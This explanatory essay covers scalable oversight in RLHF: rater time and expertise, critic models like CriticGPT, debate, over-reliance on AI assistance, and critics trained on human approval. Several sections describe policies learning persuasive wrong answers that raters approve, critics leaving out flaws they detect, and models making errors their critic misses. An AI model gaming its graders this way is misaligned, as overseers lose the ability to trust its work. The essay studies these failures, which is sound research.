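Whether a model aims for its grader's approval or has only picked up habits that score well, it does good work only where the grader can recognize it, so better human judgment should help in either case. That judgment has plenty of room to improve, since the raters in the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues had only three minutes to evaluate an answer and ten to evaluate a program. Developers can pay for more time and expertise, or they can train a second model, called a critic, to show raters what they missed.

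### Slower and more expert raters

Ordinary preference labels take little time. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a project to simulate individual raters, timed 21 people on 100 items each in two datasets. A judgment took just under a minute on average, and explaining it aloud afterward took about five more minutes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters under time pressure rely on surface features. It advises developers to watch for suspiciously fast ratings and avoid pay schemes that penalize careful thought. It also recommends separate questions about accuracy, completeness and clarity, because people who give only an overall verdict tend to judge by whichever quality stands out.

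Experts may notice what other raters miss. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared experts with crowdworkers on conversations about personal troubles. In 48% of conversations where the experts' median rating marked a response as dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. The experts were more consistent, but they weren't necessarily right, since people with the same training can share a mistake.

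Expert time is also expensive, so researchers ration it. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which collects expert evaluations of legal answers, asks experts to spend no more than 20 minutes on each evaluation, even if they feel they need longer. Some evaluations come with documents of more than 100 pages, which the experts may skim. They could easily miss a clause on page 70 that makes an answer wrong.

Written feedback can get more out of each judgment, but it takes longer. Going by *PERSONAJUDGE*, a person takes about six times as long to make a judgment with an explanation as without one, so comments save time only if they cut the number of judgments by more than a factor of six. In Ye and Benton's experiments, comments did this for research plans, but for short stories they did so only if a developer settled for part of the improvement. This comparison is rough because the expert in those experiments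 was a stronger model, and people may write less useful comments.

Time and experience don't guarantee that a rater will find an error. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors review code with deliberately inserted bugs. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, but they caught substantially fewer of the bugs than a language model did.

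### How developers train and use a critic

A critic reads a question and an answer, then writes a list of the answer's flaws. The rater reads this list alongside the answer, decides which criticisms are sound, and gives a verdict. Only the verdict goes into the preference data.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) built an early critic at OpenAI for summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They trained the model to imitate critiques written by people. Labelers then looked for flaws in new summaries, and those who were shown up to eight of the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who worked without them.

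Some of those extra flaws could have been spurious, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries, each with a known flaw. Labelers found that flaw 27% of the time without assistance and 45% with it, so even with help they missed it more than half the time. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted labelers' critiques to be valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted labelers' critiques, so the gain didn't come just from labelers accepting everything on the list.

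McAleese and colleagues moved on to code and trained their critic, CriticGPT, with RLHF:

1. A contractor edits a program written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug and describes the bug as if reporting it in a code review. The contractor also checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The same contractor compares several critiques of the altered program. The ratings cover whether each one mentions the inserted bug, misses other serious problems, invents problems or nitpicks, and how good it is overall.
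3. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings, and PPO trains the critic to score well on it.
4. When someone uses the critic, a search generates 28 candidate critiques and keeps the one with the highest value of reward + λ · (number of passages criticized). A larger λ favors longer critiques.

Contractors can check a critique against the inserted bug. They agreed more often about which of two critiques was better when they had a known bug to refer to. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

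### Flaws found and flaws invented

Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made by itself. The natural bugs were easier and usually less severe because the test used only those that a rater had already caught.

The errors that matter most for RLHF are the ones raters miss. To look for them, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Reviewers without critiques lowered the rating that much for only 6% of answers that had been called flawless.

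This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's performance, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. If it flagged half of all the answers, it would have exposed problems in 12% of the whole set. Some reviewers may also have believed a bad critique. Even so, the result means that hundreds of faulty answers had passed as perfect in ChatGPT's training data, and that a critic trained almost entirely on code could find them.

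CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and flagged trivial issues far more often than people did. Longer critiques were more likely to identify real bugs, but also to report false ones. Suppose each comment independently has a 20% chance of identifying the serious bug and a 15% chance of describing one that doesn't exist. A critique with two comments has a 36% chance of identifying the bug and a 28% chance of including a false alarm. With eight comments, those chances rise to 83% and 73%.

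People working with the critic improved this balance. They often deleted its comments, and their reviews were more thorough than those of people working alone and contained fewer invented bugs than the critic's. But the teams found no more bugs than the critic did by itself. Contractors preferred the teams' reviews to unassisted human reviews 60% of the time, and they preferred the critic's reviews about as often.

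How many false alarms a developer should accept depends on what they cost. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later code reviewer that OpenAI built into its programming agent, Codex. They want it to make a comment only when the expected benefit is positive:

P(correct) · cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) · cost of a false alarm > 0

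Suppose a real bug would waste an hour, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes. A comment is then worth making if it is more than 37.5% likely to be right. For a bug that would waste ten hours, about 5% is enough.

Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss some bugs to reduce false alarms, because engineers ignore a reviewer that raises too many. They prefer the opposite tradeoff for automatic graders used in training, where catching as many errors as possible matters more, and they warn against using one verifier for both jobs. A policy trained too hard against an oversensitive grader may become overcautious or adopt a stilted style, and human raters who believe false alarms could plausibly teach it the same habits.

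### From more flaws to better verdicts

Finding more flaws doesn't necessarily help a rater choose the better answer, which is what preference training needs. McAleese and colleagues tested this with difficult competition problems. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick which of two programs passed all the tests, without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. The researchers suspect this was because they had drawn many samples to find convincing programs but only one critique for each. Leike, who worked on both of OpenAI's critic projects, called the verdict "a resounding 'maybe'" in his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

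Saunders and colleagues had run into the same difficulty when labelers compared two summaries. Critiques written by people made the labelers significantly more accurate, measured against the combined verdicts of five unassisted labelers. Model-written critiques gave only small improvements that could have been noise. Critiques can evidently improve comparisons, but those early models didn't write good enough ones.

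In a debate, the rater weighs the arguments for both sides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measured what judges believed beforehand, so that answers they already knew would not count as successes for debate. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a substantial improvement that still left them wrong more than 40% of the time. On related subtopics it rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which was not statistically significant. When the judges were weaker language models, debate sometimes helped and sometimes made them less accurate.

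None of this directly shows that assisted ratings produce a better policy. McAleese and colleagues thought testing this would be too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training. They point out that this assumption could be false if critics introduce consistent biases of their own.

### Over-reliance on the assistant

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured how much this happens when people check facts. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, each already labeled accurate or inaccurate by more careful human raters.

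Their assistant searched the web, selected evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave the majority verdict. The assistant judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the assistant 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the assistant raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

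The researchers then showed raters different parts of the assistant's work on the uncertain sentences. Raters who saw only search results and selected quotations were more accurate than unassisted raters when the assistant's hidden verdict was right (79.3% compared with 71.3%) and about as accurate when it was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%). Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict were even more accurate when it was right (84% to 86%), but significantly less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out. Showing raters two opposing arguments, as in a very short debate, avoided over-reliance but didn't make them more accurate, possibly because they ignored both.

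With the evidence-only version and majority votes on the uncertain sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of this gain may be due to practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, raters from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time without any help, and dividing the work between them and the assistant gave 90.3%. By then, showing them the evidence made no significant difference, and showing them the assistant's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Training raters worked well in this experiment, but the assistance stopped helping them, so a developer would have to keep testing whether an assistant still helps.

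Other studies found that people relied on suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowdworkers labeling deliberately ambiguous material moved toward the labels that a language model proposed. It is unclear whether experts would resist better, but *EduPanel* (2026) describes a good way to find out. Twelve experts rated teaching videos alone and then with AI scores, some of which the researchers had secretly replaced with scores at least two points off. The experts knew that the assistant could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. Developers could test RLHF raters the same way, since a rater who accepts most of the planted errors is only repeating the assistant's opinion.

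Over-reliance can also make bad labels look good. If a hundred raters defer to one critic, they will agree with each other more, and a reward model trained on their choices will predict their later choices more accurately. Both are usually signs of good data, but here they would only show that the raters had repeated the critic's mistakes.

### When better raters still favor the worse style

Making raters more accurate does not always change what training rewards. Suppose a policy can answer in a plain style that is right 50% of the time or a persuasive style that is right 45% of the time. Raters approve 80% of right answers in either style, 45% of wrong plain answers, and 70% of wrong persuasive answers. They therefore approve 62.5% of all plain answers (0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.45) and 74.5% of all persuasive answers (0.45 × 0.80 + 0.55 × 0.70), so training favors the style that is wrong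 more often.

Suppose a critic lowers false approval to 20% for plain answers and 30% for persuasive ones. Raters believe some of its false alarms, so approval of right answers also falls, to 75%. The table compares this critic with a much weaker one that catches errors only in persuasive answers. Rater accuracy is the share of correct verdicts when half the answers are in each style.

| | Right answers approved | Wrong plain answers approved | Wrong persuasive answers approved | Rater accuracy | Plain style's approval | Persuasive style's approval |
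|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 80% | 45% | 70% | 60% | 62.5% | 74.5% |
| General critic | 75% | 20% | 30% | 75% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Critic for persuasive errors only | 80% | 45% | 48% | 66% | 62.5% | 62.4% |

The general critic makes raters far more accurate, but they still favor the persuasive style overall. With the narrower critic, they make many more mistakes but slightly favor the better style.

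To see why, let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of plain and persuasive answers that are right, f₁ and f₂ the false approval rates for the two styles, and a the approval rate for right answers. The persuasive style wins when

(1 − q₂) · f₂ − (1 − q₁) · f₁ > a · (q₁ − q₂)

The left side is the approval that the persuasive style gains from its errors, and the right side is the approval it loses by being right less often. With the general critic's numbers, the inequality becomes 0.55 · f₂ − 0.10 > 0.0375, so the persuasive style earns less approval overall only if false approval of its errors falls below 25%. The gap between the two false approval rates would have to shrink from 10 points to less than 5. A critic that catches 80% of plain errors and 70% of persuasive ones performs well on average, but the persuasive style still earns more approval.

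The general critic weakens the incentive. Suppose the base model uses each style half the time and the reward is the logarithm of a style's approval rate. At β = 0.1, the best policy uses the persuasive style 85% of the time without the critic and 64% with it. Harder optimization undoes much of this benefit. At β = 0.02, the best policy uses the persuasive style 94% of the time even with the critic.

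A developer should therefore measure assisted raters' false approval rate separately on answers from before and after preference training, because a single average can hide the gap. The closest published figures come from Codex. Trębacz and colleagues report that programmers changed their code in response to 53% of the AI reviewer's comments on human-written changes, but only 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by Codex. When the researchers gave the reviewer less computation, its ability to find known bugs also declined faster on Codex's code than on people's. The difference is not large and could reflect differences between the two sets of code, but a critic that works less well on the policy's own output would allow a gap in false approval rates to persist.

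Developers can also train the policy to make its errors easier to see. In his talk, Leike describes an experiment in which one model tried to solve grade-school mathematics problems correctly, while another wrote wrong solutions designed to look right. A small verifier model learned to tell the correct solutions from the wrong ones, and both models earned reward for convincing it. As training went on, people who had 45 seconds per solution judged solutions faster and more accurately. When the researchers instead rewarded a single model only for correct answers, people got worse at judging its solutions. However, the more checkable model solved fewer problems than it could have, and the method needs problems with known answers.

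### The critic also learns from human approval

CriticGPT's reward came from contractors' ratings of its critiques. If training can produce persuasive wrong answers, it can presumably also produce persuasive wrong critiques. A second critic could check the first, but it too would learn from what people approve, so each new critic would have the same problem. This regress is a serious objection to relying on critics, and defenders have two main replies.

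People can check a specific flaw more easily than they can judge a whole answer. Suppose a critic says that a function for counting days fails between 28 February and 1 March 2024. The rater runs it, gets 1 instead of 2, and doesn't have to trust the critic. The same is true of a quotation that doesn't appear in its source or a mistake in arithmetic. In such cases it hardly matters how the critic learned to find flaws, because the rater can verify them directly.

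The reply is weaker when a claim depends on context. OpenAI hired very experienced engineers to evaluate its code reviewer's comments, and they found it hard to tell whether comments on code they didn't maintain were correct. In a talk with the same title as the article, Trębacz described several cases of dismissing a comment on familiar code and discovering, after an hour's work, that it was right. A rater with only ten minutes would have rejected the valid criticism, and training would have taught the critic not to make it.

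For some questions, checking a criticism may be no easier than answering the original question. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to solve climate change, where a criticism may depend on difficult economic questions whose answers depend on the future climate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives an example from AI safety, where someone has to judge how much evidence one experiment provides about whether a different model is scheming. Experts may disagree about that no matter how finely they divide the work.

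A critic can also omit a flaw, which leaves the rater nothing to check. Saunders and colleagues found that using their model's direct judgments of whether summaries were flawed led to better choices than having people rely on the flaws it wrote down. The model apparently detected some problems that it didn't explain, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether judging gets easier with each level of criticism. (This is a different group from the one that studied misleading answers.) They had 32 people answer exam questions, critique pairs of answers, and then critique pairs of critiques. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for answers to 83% for critiques and 91% for critiques of critiques. But a critique of critiques builds on two answers and two critiques,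 so it takes about five times the work of one answer. A majority vote among five answers, which takes similar work, was right 82% of the time in mathematics, 9 points lower than critiques of critiques. On civil service exam questions, the gap was only about 2 points.

The pattern was less regular when people judged a model that was better than they were at the task. On an English test, the larger of two models answered 65.6% of questions correctly. People who read its answers got 67.2%, those who also read its critiques got 64.1%, and those who read one more level got 71.9%. The human experiments used 64 questions per test, so one question is worth 1.6 points if this test was the same size. These results give some hope that people can supervise a stronger model, but they don't show that each additional level makes the job easier. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites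 a broader experiment with four oversight games, in which every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

The other reply to the regress is that developers can test critics on planted errors. Someone who has inserted a bug knows where it is, so they won't mistake an eloquent critique that misses it for a thorough one. McAleese and colleagues used this knowledge in training as well as testing, so the critic's reward depended partly on whether it caught the known bug and not only on a contractor's impression. This is a good answer where the planted errors resemble the ones models make.

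Planted errors often don't resemble natural ones. Leike says in his talk that it is quite difficult to make them natural and that their distribution matters a lot. Before McAleese and colleagues added the final search, CriticGPT had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Contractors can also plant only errors that they understand, so their tests reveal little about mistakes that no contractor would recognize. Leike proposes training models to plant errors that are as subtle and severe as possible. That would extend the tests beyond what contractors can invent, although someone would still have to confirm that each change made the answer worse.

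Planted errors also don't show whether a policy is learning to make errors its critic misses. In Codex, the same model writes and reviews the code, so it may overlook the same bugs in both roles. Trębacz and colleagues watch for this by comparing how often the reviewer finds problems worth fixing in Codex's code and in code written by people. If the reviewer began to find fewer problems in Codex's code, they would still have to work out whether the code had improved or its bugs had become harder for the reviewer to detect.
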